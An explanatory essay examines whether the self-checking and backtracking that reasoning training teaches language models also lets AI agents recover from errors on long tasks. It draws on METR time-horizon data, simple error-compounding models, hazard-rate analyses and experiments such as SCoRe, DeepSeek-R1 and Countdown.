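# Do backtracking and self-checking in AI reasoning also drive error recovery in AI agents?

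## The claim and the background needed to judge it

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Over the past few years, developers have turned language models into reasoning models, by training them to work through a problem at length before answering, and into agents, by connecting them to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of the leading systems of 2026 are both reasoning models and agents.

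Reasoning models learn to check their intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. According to one argument, these same behaviors keep an agent's mistakes from accumulating over a long task. If so, a developer who improves a model's reasoning also lets the model complete longer tasks alone, whether or not the developer intends to. Otherwise, reasoning and autonomy could advance separately.

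### Reasoning models

A chain of thought is the text a model writes to itself before it gives an answer or takes an action. If a model is asked how many pens remain after a shop receives 17 boxes of 24 pens and throws away 9 broken ones, its chain of thought might begin with 17 × 24 = 398, check this by splitting up the product (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, together 408), discard 398, and finish with 408 − 9 = 399. Recomputing the product is self-verification, which means the model checks its own intermediate result within the chain of thought.

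Backtracking is a bigger step, in which a model abandons a line of thought and returns to an earlier point in it. A model working on x² − 5x + 3 = 0 may look for whole numbers that would factor the expression, find none, go back to the original equation and apply the quadratic formula. In both examples, nothing outside the text signalled a problem. Researchers call fixing an error without such a signal intrinsic self-correction.

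Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers to checkable problems, mostly in mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the submitted code against tests. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce text resembling the successful attempts. If attempts that include a check end in the right answer more often, training makes checking more common, and nobody has to grade the intermediate steps. A reasoning model is one that has had this training, or one that runs with its long chain of thought switched on.

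### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps and sees the result of each action. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions. A run is one attempt at a task, which the harness records as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations.

Error recovery means getting an agent's run back on course after a mistake. For example, a coding agent is asked to fix a program that misreads dates. It edits the function that interprets dates and runs the project's tests, and three tests that used to pass now fail. The agent works out from the error messages that other parts of the program relied on the old behaviour, so it restores the original file and makes a narrower edit somewhere else. The tests then pass.

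Recovery has two parts, and one can happen without the other. Detection is noticing that something has gone wrong, and repair is undoing the error or working around it. In the example, most of the detection came from the tests. Failing tests and error messages are environment feedback, meaning signals from outside the model. The agent itself ran the tests, took their result seriously, and picked a sensible repair.

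### The argument and its yardstick

In numbered form the argument is this:

1. Reasoning training teaches models to check their work and to backtrack.
2. Long agent runs fail because errors compound.
3. Recovering from an error in a run uses the same skills as checking and backtracking in a chain of thought.
4. So reasoning training lengthens the runs that an agent can complete.

The usual measure for the conclusion is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success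 rate. METR's current figures are in a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that most of the human times used for the new figures are estimates.

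METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A more basic limit for the present argument is that time horizons are based on how often runs succeed, so an agent that hardly ever makes mistakes can have the same horizon as one that makes them constantly but always recovers.

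So the conclusion can be true while premise 3 is false. Reasoning training might lengthen runs by making each step more accurate or by improving the initial plan, without improving recovery. The argument predicts rising horizons in reasoning models, but so do several other explanations.

Premise 2 is also open to some doubt. It rests on simple arithmetic (at 99% reliability per step, and with no recovery, a hundred-step run has no errors about 37% of the time), and it fits what evaluators have seen. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. But METR's data also contain a pattern that random slips do not explain well. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time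 on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR currently runs each task six times. If each run were a coin toss, all six would come out the same about 3% of the time. So a good share of the failures on long tasks must come from something particular to the task, perhaps a step the agent cannot do or a misunderstanding it repeats on each attempt. Recovery skills might help with these failures too, but not by fixing random slips before they accumulate.

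### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

People imply this argument more often than they state it, and the closest thing to a direct statement comes from OpenAI's history. A TechCrunch article, reposted as Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, quotes the OpenAI researcher El Kishky on watching an early reasoning model: "It would notice mistakes and backtrack". According to the article, OpenAI soon concluded that such models' planning and fact-checking abilities could be useful for powering agents. A reworded version, All Global News' *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, adds that the reasoning model o1 grew out of work by a team named "Agents", and that the company at first drew no distinction between reasoning models and agents. These accounts are good evidence that OpenAI expected reasoning abilities to help agents, but they don't test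 whether that expectation was correct.

Kwa and colleagues attribute longer horizons partly to a better ability to adapt to mistakes and partly to better logical reasoning, but they do not derive either factor from the other.

Forum writers have mostly argued about the conclusion, premise 4, by asking whether time horizons grew faster when developers scaled up reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. An earlier post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), reports a smaller speed-up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with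 about 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. ryan_greenblatt had thought it arguable that greatly scaled-up reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but that didn't happen, and there were no very large jumps.

Neither post isolates the effect of reasoning training, because developers were also training on agent tasks during those years. *How to game the METR plot* treats this as the main explanation. It argues that the longer tasks in METR's suite were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, which the laboratories were training for, and that the relevant range held only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes moved the horizon substantially. METR has since added longer tasks, which helps with the small sample but doesn't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of practice on similar tasks.

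Other doubts concern the earlier premises. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), a study of how supervised examples and reinforcement learning combine to produce reasoning, cites a hypothesis that conflicts with premise 1 as worded. The hypothesis is that reinforcement learning on checkable problems does not create new reasoning skills but amplifies ones the model already picked up in pretraining, the initial phase of learning from large amounts of text. This may matter less than it seems to for someone worried about autonomy, because amplifying a skill also makes it more useful. It would matter a great deal to a developer who hoped to keep error recovery out of a model by leaving it out of the later training.

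Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, give two reasons to doubt the claim. They report that intrinsic self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without external grounding, which makes the skill that supposedly carries over to agents seem unreliable even in reasoning. They also find that the harness (the software that runs the model as an agent), rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, since the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. If so, much of what people call the model's recovery may be retry logic that an engineer wrote.

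Some researchers train error recovery separately. *ReflectPO* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method for error recovery in long agent tasks, and describes getting agents to identify their own errors and recover from them as an open challenge. Researchers who offer a solution have a reason to call the problem open, but such a method would have little to improve if reasoning training alone had already solved it.

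In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview from September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein asked how models could solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet often fail at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. He tentatively answered that task length tracks something like the number of actions a task requires, which is separate from how much expertise it takes. That supports premise 2 but is awkward for premise 3, because the models winning at olympiad mathematics were reasoning models, and whatever checking habits they had gained in training were not enough to get them through the errands. Agents have improved enormously since, so the gap was evidently not permanent, but what closed it is in dispute.

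### What "the same skills" could mean

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "same" in premise 3, which people use for at least three different claims.

The behavioural claim is that models that are good at catching their own mistakes in a chain of thought are also good at recovering from errors in agent runs. To test it, one measures both skills across many models and looks for a correlation. A raw correlation would be very weak evidence, since newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. A correlation that persists among models of similar general ability would support the claim. A model that verifies its mathematics well but repeats the same failing command twenty times would count against it, and a whole class of such models would refute it.

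The training claim is that improving one skill improves the other. A clean experiment would train a model's reasoning on mathematics alone, with no tools, and measure before and after how well it recovers from the same errors planted in agent runs. The errors need to be planted because otherwise a model that merely makes fewer mistakes would seem to recover better. Better recovery after the mathematics training would support the claim, while improvement only once the training includes agent runs would count against it. The reverse experiment would test whether practice at recovering in agent runs improves self-verification in mathematics.

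The strongest claim is the mechanistic one, that both skills use the same internal process. On this view, an identifiable pattern of activity inside the network causes a model to write "wait, that's wrong" in its chain of thought and also causes an agent to revert an edit. To test this, researchers would have to find such a pattern in one setting and suppress it in the other. If recovery drops while the model's other abilities stay intact, that strongly supports the claim. If suppressing the pattern stops backtracking in mathematics but the agent still reverts bad edits as before, the two skills use separate processes, at least in that model.

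None of these claims guarantees the others. Two skills can look alike because developers trained both. Training can transfer without a common mechanism, for instance if it makes the model write more before it acts. And the two skills might share a mechanism that mathematics training strengthens only on mathematics. The training claim bears most directly on whether to advance reasoning while holding back autonomy, because it concerns the effects of training a developer could choose to do. The mechanistic claim bears on that decision indirectly, because if the two skills share a mechanism, changes to the training recipe are less likely to affect one without the other.

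### Undoing a thought and undoing an action

There are good reasons to expect only partial transfer, and they lie in the difference between the two settings.

Backtracking in text uses some tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) but changes nothing outside the text. The model that wrote 398 can write 408 and carry on. The discarded text does stay in the model's context, however, and models show self-conditioning, a tendency to make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. An agent that has emailed a customer or deleted a database cannot undo that by revising its text. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) makes this limit explicit. The method keeps an agent's goals in a stack, and when a goal turns out to be blocked or misguided, the agent drops it and resumes planning from an earlier one, but this does not undo the actions it has already executed. The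 new plan has to start from whatever state the old plan left behind, which may be worse than the one the agent started from.

Some environments do let an agent undo its actions. The coding agent above could restore its file because the old version had been saved. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) introduces ReTRAIL, a framework that gives agents a rewind command. The command returns the environment to an earlier state, while the agent keeps its experience from the abandoned branch. On four benchmarks, ReTRAIL did better than methods without rewind, which suggests that part of an agent's apparent skill at recovery comes from the environment. It also did better than baselines with the same command, which suggests that recovery also depends on how well an agent has learned to use it.

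An agent has to check an irreversible action before taking it. Reasoning should help directly here, because the agent writes a chain of thought before it acts and can catch a bad command there, such as one that would delete the wrong folder. This is self-verification itself, so no analogy between thoughts and actions is needed. But it prevents an error from entering the run, whereas recovery begins only after one has entered. A study that counts finished tasks will not distinguish prevention from recovery.

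Agents can notice some errors more easily than a model reasoning without outside input. Such a model can only reread its own work, whereas an agent also gets error messages, test results and pages that fail to load. A model that is poor at intrinsic self-correction could therefore be quite good at recovery, because feedback from the environment would reveal the error and the model would only have to repair it. This advantage disappears when the environment gives no feedback. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled where there were no clear feedback loops, and the typical long-run failures that Chen and colleagues list (losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, drifting from the goal) don't produce error messages. To catch these failures, an agent has to doubt its own work unprompted, much like the mathematician, but over hours of work, when the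 original mistake may be hundreds of steps back and later decisions depend on it.

Finally, some errors come from outside the model, as when a search tool returns an outdated page, a server times out or a test fails at random. In the pen problem, every possible mistake is in the model's own text (unless the question itself is faulty), so rereading that text is a reasonable way to look for it. An agent that rereads its reasoning after a tool has failed may find no mistake. It has to work out what failed before it can choose between trying again, trying something else and distrusting what it has just read. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* treats this diagnosis as a component separate from verification, and reports that removing components one at a time showed the two to be complementary rather than redundant. Clearly stated mathematics problems with known answers give a model little practice at this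 diagnosis.

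## Working out how much recovery lengthens a run

If reasoning training improves recovery, its effect on autonomy depends on how much longer an agent's runs get when it corrects more of its mistakes. We can estimate this roughly with simple arithmetic, starting with an agent that corrects none.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the run. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. Its success rate therefore falls to s at a run length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm.

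*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and points out that run length rises steeply as accuracy nears 100%. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can go 69 steps before its success rate drops to 50%. Raising its accuracy to 99.5%, a gain that would barely register on a test of single steps, doubles the run to 138.

The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has used the same formula to argue that language models are a dead end. LeCun called them doomed in slides for a debate in March 2023, and presented the argument on one slide of a Harvard lecture a year later, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun considered this "not fixable (without a major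 redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that it assumes the per-token error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never repairs one. Under these assumptions, if e were 1%, the chance that the text is still correct would halve about every 70 tokens. Models now write correct proofs many pages long, so either e is extremely small or at least one of the assumptions fails.

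The assumption about repair drew the bluntest reply, from a commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, who pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this reply to the writer Gwern. The chance of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, as it does in the pen problem when 408 replaces 398.

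This reply defeats the formula only if e counts every error. If e counts just the errors that the model never corrects, LeCun's algebra still holds. But e then already reflects how well the model recovers, and nothing in the formula prevents training from making e very small.

The post also quotes a more careful version of LeCun's worry. A model that learns by imitating good text sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes, and each mistake takes it further from anything it has seen. A dataset of model mistakes with their corrections would help, but it would have to be many times larger than the internet. Reasoning training partly gets around this because the model practises on its own mistakes. But those mistakes are in mathematics and code, so an agent that has just emailed the wrong customer may still face a situation unlike those it trained on.

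Arbuzov and colleagues challenge a different assumption, that every token matters equally. In their model, only a small share of "key" tokens (about 9% by one measurement) can make the whole text go wrong, and the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text's length. If 90 tokens in 1,000 matter and a language model gets each of those wrong 1% of the time, the whole text is right about 40% of the time. If all 1,000 mattered, it would be right about 0.004% of the time. They have not fitted their model to data, but it illustrates that long correct outputs don't prove that a language model recovers from errors, since it may just have few chances to make serious ones.

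### Adding detection and repair

The following extension of the formula to include recovery is a simplified illustration, not a published result. At each step the agent makes an error with probability e. It detects the error with probability d and repairs a detected error with probability r. An unrepaired error ruins the run, so the probability that this happens at each step is e(1 − dr). When that probability is small, run length is roughly inversely proportional to it, so recovery multiplies run length by about 1/(1 − dr).

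For an agent that makes an error on 2% of its steps, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired (dr) | Fatal errors per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 34 | 11 |
| 1/7 | 1.7% | 40 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 346 | 111 |

An improvement in recovery lengthens a run more when the agent already recovers well. Raising dr by ten percentage points adds only about 11% to the run's length if dr starts at zero, but doubles it if dr starts at 80%. The same improvement could therefore be almost invisible in a weak agent.

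Detection limits the gain, because an agent that repairs every mistake it notices can lengthen its runs by a factor of at most 1/(1 − d). Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. If d is one in seven, perfect repair lengthens runs by about 17%, from 34 steps to 40. Error messages and failing tests raise d, so the same skill at repair lengthens runs much more where the environment provides them. A tenfold gain needs both d and r to be about 95%.

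An agent with a 0.2% error rate that repairs none of its errors also lasts 346 steps, so it would have the same time horizon as the agent in the last row.

This formula ignores false alarms. An agent that doubted everything would detect every error but also throw away good work. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model that checks each step and tries again whenever it rejects one. They prove that, with unlimited retries, checking improves accuracy if and only if the probability of accepting a wrong step and the probability of rejecting a right one add up to less than 1. Random guessing gives exactly 1, so a checker only has to do better than chance. But a checker that catches only one error in seven must reject fewer than one in seven correct steps to improve accuracy.

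Because errors are rare, even a decent checker mostly raises false alarms. If 2% of steps are wrong, and the model rejects half of those along with 5% of the correct ones, 49 of every 59 rejections are mistaken. In a chain of thought, false alarms mostly waste time. But an agent can create an error by reverting a good edit or resending an order that had already gone through.

Yu and colleagues also work out when returning to an earlier point after several rejected attempts beats retrying the last step. It does so on long enough problems, provided that the model gets enough attempts and rejects steps more often on a wrong path than on a right one. The benefit of backtracking therefore again depends on the model's ability to detect that it is on a wrong path.

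Under the detection-and-repair formula, the agent has one chance to fix each error. Miranda proposes testing a model in which the system is either on course or off course, and has some probability of getting back at every step it spends off course. In that model, success levels off as runs get longer instead of falling to zero. For example, an agent with a 2% chance of going off course at each step it is on course, and a 5% chance of returning at each step it is off course, would be on course about 71% of the time even in an extremely long run. The success rate of METR's agents keeps falling on longer tasks, so either some errors are permanent or longer tasks are more likely to contain something the agent can't do at all.

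### Errors that come in streaks

Real errors are not independent either. Rahman and colleagues used agent runs in which people had labelled every step as correct or wrong. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, which here means command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These probabilities define a two-state chain, in which each step is either correct or wrong and the odds depend only on the step before. In software engineering, the probability of a wrong step is 0.030 after a correct step and 0.404 after a wrong one. If w is the long-run share of wrong steps, then w = 0.030(1 − w) + 0.404w, which gives w = 0.030/0.626, or about 4.8%. A streak of wrong steps ends with probability 0.596 at each step, so it lasts 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps, on average. For computer use, the same calculation gives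 11.2% wrong steps and an average streak of 2.4 steps.

Streaks concentrate the errors in fewer runs. The software runs averaged 28 steps, and under the chain, a run of that length has a 43% chance of containing no wrong step. If errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate of 4.8%, the chance would be only 25%. Using an average error rate in the compounding formula will therefore underestimate how often agents finish a run without a wrong step.

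The end of a 1.7-step streak of mistakes means only that the agent has stopped making new ones, not that it has recovered. Each step is labeled according to what the agent knew at the time. If an agent breaks a file with a bad edit and then runs a sensible command somewhere else, the second step counts as correct, although the bad edit is still there. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two domains, the final step was labeled "correct". Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered only if the agent goes on to solve the task.

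This distinction greatly affects the estimates. With a 3% error rate and no recovery, an agent would last about 23 steps at 50% success. Using the 59.6% chance of leaving a streak as if it were dr would raise this to about 57. The true figure is unknown because the step labels don't contain enough information to track recovery. A chain that tracked it would need another state for an agent that acts sensibly while an earlier error remains unrepaired, and the labels don't show when an agent enters or leaves that state.

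The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% doesn't prove that one error causes the next, either, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose errors are independent within each run, but the agent gets 1% of steps wrong in 92% of runs and 50% wrong in the other 8%. If all runs are equally long, pooling them gives an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 40.8% after a wrong one, almost the same as the software figures, because most wrong steps come from the hard runs. Sinha and colleagues made models err more by planting mistakes in their context, so some of the real effect is probably causal, but pooled labels can't show how much.

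### Constant failure rates

Step labels are expensive, and most data on agents record only whether a run succeeded and how long the task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a single number per agent fits METR's data of this kind fairly well. The number is a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. It gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The task length at 80% success should be 0.32 times the length at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. (The steady doubling of horizons is a separate matter, as *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes, because it compares successive models and not one model's success at different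 lengths.)

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the failure rate in the detection-and-repair formula is constant whatever the value of dr. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors has a half-life about ten times as long as one that repairs none, but their curves have the same shape. A constant rate would count against recovery that gets better or worse during a run, but not against good recovery.

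People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. They completed more than 20% of those that took twelve hours, while a constant failure rate would give about 6%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the data might mix people of different abilities.

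In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for agents too. A reanalysis had used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k: the failure rate falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every agent had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Taken at face value, this means agents become less likely to fail as they go, perhaps because they learn their way around the task and get better at repairing errors in it. But k hardly changed as models improved. Almost all the progress came from a lower failure rate throughout the task, so even on this reading, newer models had not become more human-like in how their success held up on long tasks.

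But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord noted in a footnote to the earlier paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half have one of 5 hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. Average success is then 50% on one-hour tasks and 39% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate would give 25% at two hours. The failure rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes at two hours are on the easier tasks.

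Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Even with unlimited data, a horizon curve like METR's or Ord's can't rule out a failure rate that rises within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a comparable two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If the rate rises during a task, the two short runs will both succeed more often than the long run does, because neither reaches the riskier later part.

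Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. In the older of two data releases, comparing runs from separate batches showed signs of a rising rate in all five frontier models. In the newer release, the same comparison was possible for only five frontier models and pointed to a rising rate in three. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten frontier models showed a clear rise.

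The test also relies on strong assumptions, such as that repeated runs of a task are independent and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests, the same pattern would appear even if the failure rate stayed constant during a run. So Ord's falling failure rate now looks doubtful, but the evidence for a rising one is still weak.

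A rising failure rate, if it held up, would be consistent with agents leaving errors unrepaired and later failing because of them. In that case, better recovery could lengthen their runs a lot. A falling rate could mean that agents repair more errors as they learn the task, or that most fatal mistakes happen early, when they choose a plan. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several lengths, and inserting errors during the runs. This would separate the effect of recovery from differences in difficulty.

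## Checking what reasoning training teaches

Reasoning training can lengthen an agent's runs through recovery only if it makes the agent better at detecting or repairing errors. The first step in this argument, Premise 1, is that the training teaches models to check their work and backtrack. This premise has more direct evidence than the others because researchers can run the training on small models and count how often they check their work.

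### How a reward for the answer reaches the check

Reasoning training scores only the final answer, but it makes the model more likely to produce the whole text of a successful attempt, including any self-checks and backtracking.

One common version is group relative policy optimization, which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives attempt i in a group of n attempts at the same problem the advantage

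Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt's text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Suppose also that three of the six attempts that included a check were right, but only one of the ten without a check was. The advantages add up to about +3.5 for the checked attempts and about −3.5 for the unchecked ones. The update therefore makes checking more likely, even though the reward depended only on the answers.

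A habit unrelated to success gets no such push. If the model began half of its right attempts and half of its wrong ones with "Okay", the advantages of those eight attempts would cancel out. (A useless phrase can still spread if it tends to accompany a useful step.)

If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can strengthen only behaviours that the model already produces occasionally. A behaviour that occurs in 1 attempt in 20 will appear in more than half of all groups of 16, but one that occurs in 1 attempt in 10,000 will appear in only about one group in 600.

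### Teaching a model to revise its answer

Before reasoning models became common, researchers often treated self-correction as a separate second step. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition mathematics problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems but changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

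Training the model to imitate successful corrections produced a gain of only 1.8 percentage points between the first attempt and the second, even in the best variant. Kumar and colleagues found two reasons. A model trained on a stored set of mistakes got better at correcting those, but worse at correcting the new mistakes it made itself. Models also tended to learn to give the best first answer they could and then leave it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model trains on its own mistakes. But it still led models to leave their first answers unchanged, because an answer that is right at the first attempt gets the same reward as one that the model corrects.

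Their method, SCoRe, starts by rewarding only the second attempt and keeping the first close to what the model would have written before this training, so that there are still mistakes to correct. It then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with a matching penalty for the reverse. After this training, accuracy was 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second.

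In mathematics, most of SCoRe's improvement in second attempts came from the model leaving correct answers alone. The share of problems on which it changed a correct answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The model had fewer wrong answers left to fix, though, and the share of those it fixed rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. SCoRe improved repair more in programming, where the share of problems fixed on the second attempt roughly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

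Kumar and colleagues also tried rewarding a single attempt, which is closer to how reasoning training works. After this training, second attempts lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, so rewarding answers did not by itself produce useful revision. But the single attempts were ordinary worked solutions, which gave the model little opportunity to revise its reasoning before answering.

### The "aha moment"

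DeepSeek let its model write much longer responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) first describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model, one fresh from pretraining, using reinforcement learning alone and no worked examples. The reward was for correct answers and the right format. The model made 16 attempts at each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 later in training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

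During training, DeepSeek's model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, it stopped, wrote "an aha moment I can flag here", and started the derivation again. DeepSeek presented this as a strategy the model had developed on its own.

Other researchers soon questioned whether this behavior was new. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that when the same base model was given 500 mathematics problems, its answers contained "Aha", "wait" and attempts to verify before any reinforcement learning. The change may not have been sudden either. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more frequent, and *SRPO* (2025) also describes a gradual rise in checking and backtracking. DeepSeek's own appendix suggests that the habit came from the base model's training data, which included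 a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) compares model versions from different stages of pretraining and later training to find when "wait" first appears. It cites several more studies that found self-correction in base models. It also cites opposing evidence, including a report that self-verification emerges during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters. But that report does not give how often the base model already used such words, so readers cannot tell whether reinforcement learning created the behaviour or only made it more common.

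The two sides may be closer than they look. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts (16 attempts at each of 32 questions, over 10,400 steps). A behaviour that the base model showed once in 10,000 attempts would have come up about 500 times, so training could have reinforced it. But someone who read a few hundred of the base model's answers would probably have concluded that it never did this. A behaviour described as "already present" in the base model can therefore be very rare, and a long training run can amplify behaviours that are too rare to appear in a short one.

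Counting words such as "wait" doesn't show whether a model's checks correct anything. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) compared models that reason about images. MM-EUREKA used "aha"-like expressions about twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL, but was slightly less accurate when it did (18.7% against 20.2%). Checking may still be useful, since a model may write "wait" mostly on harder problems.

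### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

The best evidence on what a model needs beforehand comes from Countdown, a game in which the player has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing given numbers, using each at most once. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A solver might start with 30 + 4 = 34, find no way to get from 34 to 32 with 25 and 3, and go back to the original numbers. Since 32 = 8 × 4, the solver then tries to make 8 from the other three numbers and finds that 30 − 25 + 3 = 8. Finally, the solver checks that the whole expression, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, equals 32.

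*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) counted four behaviours, all of which appear in this solution. Giving up on 34 is backtracking, and checking the final expression is verification. Working from the target to 8 × 4 is backward chaining, and deciding to make 8 first is subgoal setting.

"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compared two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after the same reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Both started at a similarly low level, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. From about step 30 of 250, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout. Even before the training, Qwen showed more of all four behaviours studied, which were verification, backtracking,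 setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also rarely backtracked, so size was not enough to make up for the difference.

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone proves little. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, trained Qwen and Llama to imitate 1,000 of them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when the examples included backtracking. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while backward chaining and subgoal setting declined.

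To test whether the examples had only taught Llama to write more before answering, Gandhi and colleagues used examples with an empty chain of thought, and others with a chain of the usual length made of placeholder text. With either set, Llama reached only 30–35%, about the same as without examples. Qwen performed worse with the empty chains and no longer showed its earlier behaviours.

More surprisingly, examples whose final answers were all wrong worked as well as correct ones, provided that they showed the right behaviours. This fits the way the reward works, since the examples only have to get the model to try checking and backtracking, and reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that succeed.

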